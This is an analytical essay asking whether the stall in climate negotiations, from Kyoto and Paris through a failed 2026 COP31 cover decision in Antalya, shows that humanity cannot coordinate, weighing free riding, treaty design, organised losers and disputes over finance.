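# Climate Gridlock from Kyoto to Paris as Evidence of Coordination Incapacity

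## What the climate record is said to prove

Climate gridlock is the long stall in international efforts to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which they have negotiated ever since. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 called for almost every country to choose its own target. Yet emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2), the gas that causes most of the warming, kept rising. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a review by 23 researchers from several disciplines, reports that emissions in 2018 were about 60% above their 1990 level.

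Some people take the climate record as evidence about the whole human species. James Lovelock, the British scientist known for the Gaia theory that the Earth regulates itself, told the Guardian in March 2010 that he did not think humans had yet evolved to be clever enough to handle a situation as complex as climate change. *Lovelock on Climate Change*, a page of quotations on his website, includes the remark. According to the site's press list, *In the media*, he also blamed inertia and democracy for the lack of action.

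The same pessimism appears in debates about other dangers. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) questions what she describes as common wisdom, that agreeing not to build more dangerous AI is incredibly hard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some future inventions could devastate civilisation unless the world has much stronger global governance. If the climate record proved that humanity cannot coordinate, that would matter to both debates.

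### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the inference runs as follows:

1. Governments knew of the danger.
2. They knew the remedy, which was to burn less fossil fuel.
3. Cuts stalled.
4. Therefore humanity cannot coordinate against shared dangers.

The opening premises are fairly well supported. Stoddard and colleagues report that by the late 1980s, influential industrialists, scientists and politicians agreed that climate change was a real concern and required action. In 1988, the UN General Assembly took up the subject and governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Moderate cuts and a gradual move away from fossil fuels could then have averted much of the change that is now unavoidable. Instead, people emitted more fossil CO2 between 1990 and 2019 (872 billion tonnes) than in the previous 240 years (804 billion).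 However, the people who knew about the problem were mostly elites. Saying "humanity knew" somewhat overstates the case, because public understanding spread only in the 1990s and stayed limited.

"Cuts stalled" combines three failures that can happen separately. A negotiation fails when governments do not reach the agreement they came to make, as in Copenhagen in 2009, when they could not settle on a meaningful successor to Kyoto. A country misses a target when it emits more than it promised. And global emissions can rise even when talks succeed and every country keeps its word. This could happen under Kyoto because it bound only industrialised countries, while developing countries released about half of the CO2 emitted in the three decades after 1990. By the time the Paris conference opened, 184 countries had submitted pledges, which was a diplomatic success, but emissions would still have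 kept rising to 2030 even if every pledge had been met. Emissions have also dipped for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, after the 2008 financial crisis and in the pandemic year of 2020.

Green (2023), in *Global Climate Policy Beyond the Paris Agreement*, agrees with the criticism that the UN process has measured its progress by diplomatic successes instead of environmental outcomes. She also finds that nearly all the major emitters made pledges too weak for the Paris goal of 1.5°C, and that by 2023 they had not adopted policies that would meet even those pledges.

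The difference between rising emissions and failed negotiations matters a good deal for the four-step argument. Rising emissions do the damage, but they are only indirect evidence about coordination because economic growth and fuel prices also affect them. A collapsed negotiation is direct evidence about coordination, though rather poor evidence about the atmosphere.

### Why carbon dioxide is a stock problem

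Smoke from a bonfire is a flow problem: put out the fire and the air soon clears. CO2 accumulates. The UN's scientific panel, the IPCC, reported in 2021 that warming rises in a nearly straight line with all the CO2 that people have ever emitted. Its best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. If E stands for cumulative emissions in billions of tonnes, then

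warming ≈ 0.45°C × (E / 1,000).

People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, so the rule gives 1.08°C. The IPCC estimate of warming up to the 2010s is 1.07°C. (The closeness is partly luck, since methane adds to the warming and particles from air pollution subtract from it.)

A country that halves its yearly emissions still adds to the stock of CO2 in the atmosphere, only more slowly. Temperature stabilises at net zero, when people remove as much CO2 as they emit. The IPCC estimated that people could emit another 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. That is much less than they had emitted in the previous three decades. The longer countries delay, the faster they must cut later. Stoddard and colleagues argue that wealthy countries would now have to cut emissions by more than 10% a year to meet the Paris goals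 fairly, unless someone later removes CO2 on a planetary scale. This makes climate a harsh test of coordination, because states that learn to cooperate thirty years late must still deal with the CO2 that built up in the meantime.

The harm also lags behind the emission. According to the IPCC, if the world followed a low-emission path instead of a high one, the difference in global temperature would emerge from natural variability within around 20 years. The drop in emissions in 2020 had no detectable effect on temperature, and the concentration of CO2 kept rising. Sea level responds even more slowly. Over the next 2,000 years it would rise by about 2 to 3 metres if warming were held to 1.5°C, and by 19 to 22 metres with 5°C, although the panel has low confidence in those figures. So a government that taxes carbon this year asks voters to pay for a difference in temperature that will show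 up several elections later.

CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Oslo does the same damage as a tonne emitted in Jakarta. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tonne does $100 of damage worldwide, and that a country that would suffer 2% of this damage could avoid emitting the tonne for $20. The world would gain $80 overall, but the country would spend $20 to save itself $2. If it considers only its own interest, it will make only the cuts that cost less than $2 a tonne.

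### Free riding and two small games

A safe climate is a public good, meaning that nobody can withhold its benefits from those who did not help provide it. The country in the example has an obvious motive to free ride, which means enjoying the benefits of others' efforts without contributing. A collective-action problem arises when each party does best by not contributing, even though all would be better off if all contributed.

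The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of such a problem. If either of two countries, A or B, cuts emissions, it bears a cost of 3 and both countries gain 2. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not cut | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. Either way, A does better by not cutting. The same is true for B, so neither cuts and each gets 0, when each could have had 1. Trust does not help, because A would still gain by free riding even if it were certain that B would cut.

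In a variant of this example, cutting emissions still costs each country 3 and brings each a benefit of 4 when both cut, but there is no benefit unless both do.

| Stag hunt | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| A does not cut | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only together. Each country now prefers to cut if the other does, so an agreement to cut needs no enforcement. But mutual inaction is stable too, because cutting alone is expensive. If A believes that B will cut with probability p, A's expected payoff from cutting is p − 3(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than 3/4. Reassurance could solve a stag hunt, whereas solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for instance with penalties or side payments.

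Both tables treat a country as one player with one payoff. Harstad (2024) explicitly makes the same simplification in *On International Cooperation*, an economist's survey of climate treaty models. He assumes that a single benevolent decision maker chooses each country's emissions and investments. He calls domestic politics essential in the real world but leaves it to a separate chapter.

The coordination explanation leaves out distributive conflict, a struggle within or between countries over who gains and who loses from a policy. Suppose a carbon law would bring each of a million households $5 a year and cost one coal company $3 million a year, for a net national gain of $2 million a year. The law fails without any foreign country's involvement, because the company hires lobbyists and hardly anyone writes to a legislator over $5.

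### Four readings of the stall

The four-step argument works only if the stall came from a general incapacity, meaning a defect in people or states that would hinder their response to any shared danger. Lovelock's complaint that people are not clever enough fits this, but his complaint about democracy places the fault in one form of government and implies that autocracies should have done better.

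A narrower explanation is that states fail at problems with this incentive structure but may manage others well enough. Scholars have long viewed climate this way, and Green repeats the stock phrase "the mother of all collective-action problems". In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites, and judged the evidence for the free-riding model weak relative to its influence. They argue that collective-action models imply that countries match one another's policies and do nothing without a formal agreement to limit free riding.

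*Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (Kennard and Schnakenberg 2023) raised three concerns about Aklin and Mildenberger's argument, and the pair answered them in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). The simple models give some grounds for doubting both implications. In the prisoner's dilemma above, B's best choice is the same whatever A does, so B has no reason to match A. In Harstad's dynamic model, when one country emits more, others later emit less because they face a larger stock of gas, which is the opposite of matching. Free riding also does not imply zero effort, as the country that still makes its $2 cuts shows. The safer prediction is that countries acting alone will cut emissions roughly as far as their self-interest justifies.

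Perhaps the treaties were badly designed. Harstad shows that a short-term agreement can leave its members worse off than no agreement. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can limit its emissions cheaply, so in the next round of bargaining it gets a smaller allowance than countries that invested less. Governments foresee this and invest less beforehand, and if investment falls far enough, everyone loses. Another flaw is that the UNFCCC's members never agreed on voting rules and decide even trivial matters by consensus. But the evidence that design is to blame is thin. Kyoto and Paris are the only two global climate agreements of their kind, and Harstad himself says that two data points are not enough, which is why he turns to theory. Two cases are also too few to establish a general incapacity to coordinate.

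Another explanation is that companies and industries that would lose from climate policy organise to block it at home, like the coal company in the example. Green groups the opposing sides by the assets they own. Oil companies, utilities and heavy industry hold assets that lose value if the world stops burning fossil fuel, and she cites a 2017 estimate that such losses could reach about $7 trillion by 2050 in oil and gas production alone. Owners of assets that warming threatens, such as houses on low-lying coasts, are scattered and politically weaker. Makers of clean technology could offset the influence of the fossil fuel industries, but they are still few, and trade associations that usually oppose climate policy outspend the renewable ones by 14 to one.

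These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Source of the stall | The same states, facing another shared danger | Cuts should resume after |
|---|---|---|
| General incapacity | fail again, whatever the payoffs | no reform that leaves people and states as they are |
| Incentive structure | succeed where joining pays, fail where free riding pays | a change in payoffs, such as trade penalties or cheaper clean energy |
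| Treaty design | succeed or fail with the terms of the treaty | new terms, even with the same states and technology |
| Organised losers | succeed where the losers are weak or governments compensate them | a shift of power at home, with or without a treaty |

One clear success by the same countries against a comparable danger would therefore seriously weaken the claim that they are generally unable to coordinate. It would not by itself show which of the other explanations is right, because that problem might have had payoffs more favorable to cooperation, and also a better treaty and less powerful groups that stood to lose from action.

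Free riding and organised losers are the hardest pair of explanations to separate, since both can operate together. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, begins with fossil fuel producers who lobby against policy or pass its costs to consumers, and still concludes that climate is a global collective-action problem in which states defect. Lobbying makes emissions cuts politically harder for a government, and that difficulty then affects how it weighs cooperating with other governments against defecting. Cuts that would benefit a country whatever other countries did help to separate the two explanations, because fear of foreign free riders cannot be the reason a government refuses them.

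Some of the stall may fit none of the four. Stoddard and colleagues examined nine explanations, among them energy systems, high-carbon lifestyles and the habits of economic modellers, and concluded that any single narrative would be misleading. They found power to be a common thread, but they had favoured co-authors with a talent for criticising orthodoxy, which made that finding likely.

Different explanations of the gridlock call for different remedies. Levine, in *what if climate change isn’t a tragedy of the commons?*, observes that a top-down rule is a classic solution when everyone waits for others to bear the burden, and a global authority is the largest version of such a rule. If coal companies are the obstacle instead, a global authority will still have to deal with them.

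## The negotiations from Kyoto to Antalya

Governments signed the climate convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 without binding any country to an emissions limit. They agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but did not specify that level. Industrialised countries also accepted a loosely worded aim of bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. The firm duties were to report emissions and keep meeting. Since 1995 the members have met nearly every year at a numbered conference of the parties, or COP.

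### What rich and poor countries agreed in 1992

Under Article 3 of the convention, countries are to protect the climate in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", a phrase negotiators have fought over ever since. It means that all countries share the duty, but rich countries should act first because they have emitted more and can afford more.

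The drafters applied this principle by listing countries in two annexes. Annex I listed the industrialised countries, including Russia and its former allies in eastern Europe. Annex II listed only the richer of these, which also had to help pay for developing countries' actions under the treaty. Under Article 4, how far developing countries carried out their commitments would depend on whether the rich countries provided money and technology.

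A country can move onto the industrialised list only with its own approval, and the lists have barely changed. South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and China have grown much richer since 1992, but they still count as developing countries under the convention. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, governments decided that the next treaty would add no new commitments for developing countries.

### Binding targets under Kyoto

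That next treaty was the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, in which each industrialised country accepted its own emissions target. The European Union, then of 15 members, had to emit 8% less than in 1990, the United States 7% less and Japan 6% less, while Australia could emit 8% more. Together the targets came to a cut of about 5%. They applied to total emissions from 2008 to 2012, so that one cold winter would not decide whether a country complied. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to cut by 8% received an allowance of 5 × 92 = 460 million tonnes for the five years. It could also buy unused allowances from another country, or pay for cuts in a developing country and count them as its own.

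The protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's CO2 emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36%. It had signed the protocol but never ratified it, and the Senate had voted in 1997 against any treaty that spared developing countries. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the protocol. He objected that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy.

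After his decision, the countries that might still ratify accounted for 64% of the group's emissions, including Russia's 17%. Without Russia, the others could reach only 47%, too little to bring the treaty into force. A rule meant to stop a few small states from doing so on their own had given Russia a veto. Russia ratified late in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and Kyoto took effect in February 2005.

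Unlike most environmental treaties, Kyoto penalized countries that missed their targets. A country that exceeded its allowance had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, and lost the right to sell allowances. Suppose the country with 460 million tonnes emitted 480 million. It would be 20 million over, so it would lose 26 million from its next allowance. But governments negotiated the next round of allowances among themselves, and a country that expected to lose 26 million tonnes could hold out for 26 million more.

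A country could also leave the Kyoto Protocol on a year's notice. Canada had promised to emit 6% less than in 1990 and was emitting far more. Its government gave notice in December 2011, arguing that a treaty without targets for the United States and China could not work, and that compliance would cost Canadians about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the five-year commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target. This is one of the clearest cases of free riding in the diplomatic record, although Canada was right about the treaty's limited coverage.

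Kyoto's second period ran from 2013 to 2020, and Japan and Russia took no targets for it. Most governments were so slow to ratify the amendment creating the period that it took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

### Copenhagen and the turn to pledges

Governments had set a deadline of December 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first commitment period, and more than a hundred heads of state and government came to COP15 in Copenhagen to negotiate it. Rich countries wanted the large developing economies to accept commitments, while China and India wanted to keep the existing division between developed and developing countries. On the last night, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out a short accord among themselves. Venezuela, Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others objected to it in the closing session, partly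 because they had not been involved in writing it. The conference only "took note" of the accord, so it had no formal standing.

Copenhagen is known as the great failure of climate diplomacy, and it did fail to produce a binding successor to Kyoto, but its accord set the pattern for what came later. The accord had two blank tables attached, one for industrialised countries and one for developing ones, in which countries could write whatever they were prepared to do by 2020. Most large emitters filled them in. Rich countries also promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The next COP, in Cancún, formally adopted most of this.

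### How the Paris Agreement works

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 made the system of self-set pledges permanent. Its members aim to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Under Article 4, each country writes its own climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. Each new pledge should go further than the last.

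A country must submit a pledge and take measures aimed at meeting it, but it does not have to succeed. A country that promises a 40% cut and manages 10% has not broken the treaty for that reason alone. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice narrowed this freedom somewhat in a non-binding advisory opinion, which held that states must show real diligence both in setting their pledges and in pursuing them.

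The final hours made clear how much the legal force of the text mattered. The last draft said that rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. American officials objected because a binding duty would probably have needed the Senate's approval. The organisers called "shall" a drafting error and changed it to "should", and the deal went through.

The agreement's other mechanisms rely on publicity. Under Article 13, countries report every two years on their emissions and on progress towards their pledges, and experts review the reports. Article 14 sets up a global stocktake every five years, beginning in 2023, to assess collective progress rather than grade individual countries. A committee under Article 15 oversees compliance, but it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can establish that a country failed to submit a pledge, but it cannot fine or suspend that country. Under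 Article 28, a member can leave on a year's notice once the agreement has been in force for three years.

Lawyers and political scientists call this design pledge-and-review. Game theorists have tried to explain why governments moved from binding targets to pledge-and-review. A simpler, diplomatic explanation is that the United States would not accept binding targets unless China did, and China would not accept them at all.

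The Paris Agreement also kept part of the 1992 lists' division between countries. Developed countries had won a common procedure on emissions that nearly every country now followed, but they remained the only ones obliged to provide finance. Article 9 only encourages other countries to do so.

The rule on timing has worked poorly. Countries were due to submit their third round of pledges by February 2025. Most pledges arrived much later, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), a record of the talks by independent reporters, and together they fell short of the treaty's goals. By 9 November 2026, 163 members had submitted theirs, according to UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), so about thirty still had not.

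The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump took it out in November 2020, President Biden brought it back three months later, and Trump gave notice again in January 2025. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. That month Trump also directed his government to leave the 1992 UN climate convention.

### Fossil fuels enter the texts

For almost thirty years, governments discussed emissions at COPs without agreeing on any text about giving up the fuels that cause most of them. They first singled out a fuel at COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, when they agreed to phase down coal power. India had insisted in the closing minutes on "phase down" instead of "phase out". Pardikar (2026) points out in *Counterpoint* that the agreement covered only "unabated" coal, so a plant that captured its carbon could continue.

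Two years later, at COP28 in Dubai, countries called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", and even Saudi Arabia did not block the language. The text also allowed for gas as a transitional fuel and for carbon capture, and it set no deadline for any particular country to act.

At COP30, held in the Brazilian city of Belém in November 2025, a group of countries sought a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai commitment. The conference did not adopt one, and its final text did not mention fossil fuels. The Brazilian presidency announced its own voluntary roadmap instead. IISD's *Challenging COP 30 talks elude consensus on fossil fuels deforestation* (2025) reports that observers linked the finger-pointing at the talks to a wider emphasis on national sovereignty and a fear of rules imposed from above.

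### Antalya closes without a pact

COP31 opened in Antalya on 9 November 2026 under an unusual arrangement in which Turkey hosted and held the presidency while Australia led the negotiations. The United States stayed away for the second year in a row. Turkey and Australia put much of their effort into a cover decision, which they called the Antalya Pact. A cover decision is an overarching political text that a COP may adopt in addition to its decisions on individual agenda items.

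The wording on fossil fuels weakened during the talks, according to the drafts compared in Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026). The 16 November draft contained rival options, one reaffirming the Dubai commitment and a stronger one calling for an immediate transition. Both were gone by 19 November. The final draft, dated 2 a.m. on 22 November, still had no direct reference to fossil fuels, but included an aspiration to scale up carbon capture to about a billion tonnes by 2035. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that the final draft recalled the Dubai outcome "in its entirety" without repeating what countries had promised there.

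At least 32 countries rejected this text, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). The EU's 27 members presumably make up most of the count. Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* also lists the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, Belize, the Marshall Islands and Vanuatu. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, told the closing session that the EU would not endorse a pact that did not even mention fossil fuels. Panama's negotiator objected that the draft repeated old commitments, relied too heavily on carbon capture and weakened language from earlier decisions. The conference's Turkish president, Murat Kurum, then ruled that there was no consensus and that the text had failed.

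Many developing countries would have accepted it. India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries bloc, had reservations but was ready to proceed. Ghana, speaking for the African group, was also ready to proceed. Russia and the 22 countries of the Arab group had been the main opponents of language on phasing out fossil fuels.

The text failed because some countries found it too weak and others would not accept anything stronger. Accounts differ on who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out unless it got its wording. Chatterjee and Kung wrote for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries, and much of their account rests on unnamed sources. Turkish sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had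 accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then raised objections about trade. If this is true, the gap over fossil fuels was narrower than it looked, though the presidency had just lost its pact and had strong reason to say so.

The sizes of the two camps are also uncertain. Hindustan Times counts more than 130 countries that wanted to restate the Dubai commitment. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the groups opposed to a roadmap included more than 100 developing countries. Only about 200 countries take part, so these cannot be the numbers for and against the same proposal. Some countries were probably willing to repeat the Dubai commitment but not to endorse a plan for carrying it out.

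Poor management also seems to have played a part. Chatterjee and Kung report that no new texts appeared between Thursday and the early hours of Sunday, and that several groups of developing countries were not consulted during that time. Even a well-run conference would have needed wording acceptable to both the EU and Saudi Arabia, though negotiators in Dubai had found such wording three years earlier.

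#### The comparison with Copenhagen

Several newspapers described Antalya as the first COP since Copenhagen to end without a cover decision. Both outcomes were embarrassing, but Copenhagen failed at its main task, whereas at Antalya the Paris Agreement stayed in force whatever happened to the pact. Pardikar argues that cover decisions began only with Glasgow in 2021, which would make Antalya's the first to be rejected. Her starting date is debatable, because earlier COPs also adopted broad political texts, such as "Chile Madrid Time for Action" in 2019. She argues more convincingly that presidencies draft cover decisions in a hurry, and that these texts have less legal weight than decisions on the formal agenda and no monitoring of their own.

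#### What the countries adopted

Carbon Brief points out that newspapers were wrong to report "no agreement". Daily Sabah counts 46 decisions under the convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The presidency's figure, reported in Hürriyet Daily News, is 36 agenda items, and one agenda item can produce several decisions. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, gives no total in his statement of 3 December. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026) confirms that the parties did not reach consensus on the pact and lists the main decisions on which they did.

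| Subject | What happened at COP31 |
|---|---|
| Adaptation Fund | Countries agreed that it will serve only the Paris Agreement, which settled an old dispute |
| Measuring adaptation | They set up a task force to develop 59 indicators |
| Climate finance | They agreed on workshops and reports for a two-year programme, with no new money |
| Technology | They chose the UN Environment Programme to host a support centre for developing countries |
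| Just transition | They extended a work programme by three years and agreed to phase in a new mechanism |
| Mitigation programme | No decision; the talks continue |
| Guidance on NDCs | No decision; the item moves to the next COP |

The just transition mechanism is meant to help workers and communities that lose out as countries give up fossil fuels. Some reports called it agreed and others called it deadlocked. Stiell said countries decided to make it operational "through a phased approach". *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, in the Mail & Guardian, reports that they did not settle what the mechanism would do, who would govern it or how it would run. Officials are to work on a draft in June 2027 for the following COP, so Daily Sabah's report of a timetable for the mechanism to become operational in 2027 sounds firmer than what countries had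 settled.

Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed a voluntary target to raise electricity to 35% of final energy use by 2035, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports. The rejected pact had contained the same figure. The signatories did not need consent from Saudi Arabia or the EU, but the target did not bind countries that stayed out.

### How either side can block a text

The COP decides by consensus because governments never agreed on how to vote. Their draft rules of procedure include a rule on voting, Rule 42, but they have never chosen between its alternative versions. At the first COP, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters would not accept majority decisions on substantive matters. Each conference since has applied the draft rules without Rule 42. A proposal therefore passes if no country formally objects, and the president of the conference judges whether any country has.

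This leaves the president some discretion. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference adopted the decision over Bolivia's objection, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. Two years later in Doha, the Qatari president overrode Russia's objection in much the same way. A president can overrule an isolated objector, but could not plausibly have declared a consensus at Antalya against the whole EU.

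A negotiating text's language on fossil fuels can be rated from 0, for no mention, to 10, for a phase-out with a date. In a hypothetical negotiation, oil exporters will accept anything up to 3, the EU and its allies will accept anything from 5 upwards, and all other countries will accept any number. The EU would block a text at 3, the exporters would block one at 5, and both sides would block one at 4. No text can pass, even though almost every country would accept any of them.

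Negotiators usually get past such a deadlock by trading across subjects. The exporters might move to 5 in return for a concession on carbon capture, or the EU might move to 3 in return for one on trade. Negotiators can also choose words that each side reads differently, as they did in Dubai. But a package with more parts gives more countries something to object to, and trading works badly when what one side wants costs the other side money.

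The Dubai commitment stood whether or not countries repeated it at Antalya, so the EU gave up little by rejecting a text that left it out, and it feared that a weaker text would amount to a retreat. Oil exporters could at least tolerate having no new text. Both sides could therefore accept a failure to agree, whereas the African countries that wanted a path to more adaptation finance could not get one without a deal.

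Majority voting would have produced an agreement at Antalya, but quite possibly the weak Antalya Pact rather than what the EU wanted. Under the three-quarters majority that the convention allows as a last resort for amendments, a proposal would need 147 votes if 196 countries voted, and 50 opponents could block it. The pact, which did not mention fossil fuels, would have passed easily if only the known objectors had voted against it. The Arab group and Russia together have 23 votes, too few to block stronger language alone. Whether enough other countries would have joined them depends on the disputed head count.

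Items that countries fail to finish usually go onto the next agenda automatically under Rule 16 of the same draft rules, so a failure to agree at one meeting can merely delay a decision. Countries could not agree on rules for carbon markets in Madrid in 2019, but they did in Glasgow two years later. The items they carried over at Antalya included the reform of decision-making.

### The dispute over who should pay

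The dispute over money is older than the one over fossil fuel wording and affects more of the agenda, though the wording got most of the headlines. It is a distributive conflict, in this case between states. Even if every government sincerely wanted emissions to fall, they would still have to divide the cost.

The way a carbon budget is divided can be worth trillions of dollars. Suppose the remaining budget is 500 billion tonnes of CO2 and, with invented round figures, the world consists of a rich bloc of 1 billion people that emits 15 billion tonnes a year and a poor bloc of 7 billion people that emits 25 billion. If the blocs share the budget in proportion to current emissions, the rich bloc gets 15/40, or 187.5 billion tonnes. If they share it equally per person, the rich bloc gets 1/8, or 62.5 billion. The difference is 125 billion tonnes, worth $6.25 trillion at $50 a tonne. Both blocs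 may prefer either division to no deal and still spend years fighting over which to adopt.

Developing countries want past emissions to count as well. At Antalya, India's representative asked whose emissions had exhausted the carbon budget. The final draft acknowledged that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths of the budget for 1.5°C, consistent with the IPCC's figure of about 83% by 2019, but it did not name the emitters. Saudi Arabia's negotiator argued that Arab countries had produced less than 2% of historical emissions and that wealthy industrialised nations should bear the main responsibility.

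There is a good argument for this position. A tonne of CO2 from 1950 uses as much of the carbon budget as a tonne from last year, and the countries that burned the coal got rich partly by doing so. But most people before the late 1980s did not know they were doing harm, and many of those who emitted are dead. If responsibility starts in 1990, when governments did know, developing countries account for about half of the CO2 rather than a small share. The 1992 lists also no longer match the distribution of wealth, and rich countries have argued for years that China and the Gulf states should pay too. And low historical emissions hardly justify leaving a major oil exporter free to sell the fuel that others burn.

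Rich countries have delivered climate finance late and promised less than developing countries say they need. In Copenhagen they promised $100 billion a year, but they did not pass that amount until 2022, two years after the deadline, according to the Antalya draft of 16 November. At COP29 in Baku in 2024, they agreed to take the lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025) records that the G-77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, still called this sum insufficient a year later. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported that the final draft at Antalya put developing countries' needs at $455–584 billion a year.

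The dispute over adaptation finance, the money that helps countries cope with floods, heat and rising seas, was mostly about the size of the target. In Belém, countries had called for tripling this finance by 2035 without specifying a baseline. A baseline of $20 billion would make the target $60 billion, while one of $40 billion would make it $120 billion. African countries and others wanted the text to specify $120 billion a year. An earlier draft included that figure, as allAfrica reports, but later drafts did not. The final version only asked for options on a baseline by the following year.

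Some observers concluded that the EU's stand on fossil fuels was meant to hide its reluctance to pay more. Pardikar reports that the EU had spent two weeks obstructing talks on finance and just transition, and that Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada largely took the same side on support for developing countries. The EU may still have been sincere about fossil fuels, since a government can want others to burn less oil and also want to keep its money. But Pardikar's account makes it hard to describe Antalya simply as a willing majority held back by oil exporters.

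Trade added to the mistrust. The EU now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, so that its own producers do not lose business to countries without a carbon price. Economists often recommend such charges to deter free riding. Many developing countries see the charge as a tax on poorer exporters who lack the money to clean up their factories. It can be both a deterrent and a tax on poorer exporters, and its purpose of deterring free riders does not settle who should bear its cost.

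Adaptation funding also involves both free riding and distributive conflict. Poor countries bargain with rich ones over the total, and then each donor has a reason to let the others pay. The Adaptation Fund is seeking at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, or about $300 million a year. Donors at Antalya pledged about $50 million (Down To Earth, 2026), and rich countries that gave nothing faced no penalty.

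Free-riding explains the position of the oil exporters less well. A state that lives on oil revenue may lose more from a worldwide phase-out than it would gain from a cooler climate, even if every other country complies, so its payoffs are not those of a prisoner's dilemma. Better monitoring or stiffer penalties for cheating would not make such a state want the agreement. Other countries would have to compensate it or find a way to act without its consent.

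## What happened to emissions, and how much the treaties changed them

On the second day of the Antalya conference, the Global Carbon Project, an international team of scientists that publishes a yearly account of CO2, released its figures for 2026. The team projects that CO2 from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% to 38.2 billion tonnes, which would be the first fall since the pandemic year of 2020 (Global Carbon Budget, *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, 2026). However, its range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so these emissions may have risen. Total CO2 emissions, which include those from changes in land use such as deforestation, are projected to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, a record.

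### Three ways of counting

Fossil CO2 comes from burning coal, oil and gas and from making cement. Total CO2 also includes emissions from land use. The broadest measure adds methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases, each converted into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a century. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses this measure in its annual *Emissions Gap Report*.

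| Billion tonnes a year | 1990 | Latest | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil CO2 | about 23 | 38.2 (2026, projected) | 0.9% a year over the past decade |
| Total CO2 | about 28 | 43.3 (2026, projected) | 1.7% a year in 2006–2015, then 0.3% |
| All greenhouse gases, as CO2-equivalent | about 35 to 38 | 58.4 (2025) | 1.7% a year in 1990–2015, then 0.8% |

The growth rate for fossil CO2 comes from Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026), and the rates for all greenhouse gases come from Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The 1990 values are approximate. Working back from UNEP's growth rates gives about 35 billion tonnes for all greenhouse gases in 1990, while the IPCC estimates about 38 billion.

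Emissions are far above their 1990 level on every measure, but their growth has slowed a good deal. The slowdown looks sharpest in total CO2, partly because land-use emissions averaged 21% less in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Land-use emissions are also the least certain part of the total. The peer-reviewed *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) puts total CO2 in 2024 at 42.4 billion tonnes, plus or minus 3.2 billion. Much of that error probably repeats from year to year, so the trend is more certain than the level, but a change of half a billion tonnes is still hard to be sure of.

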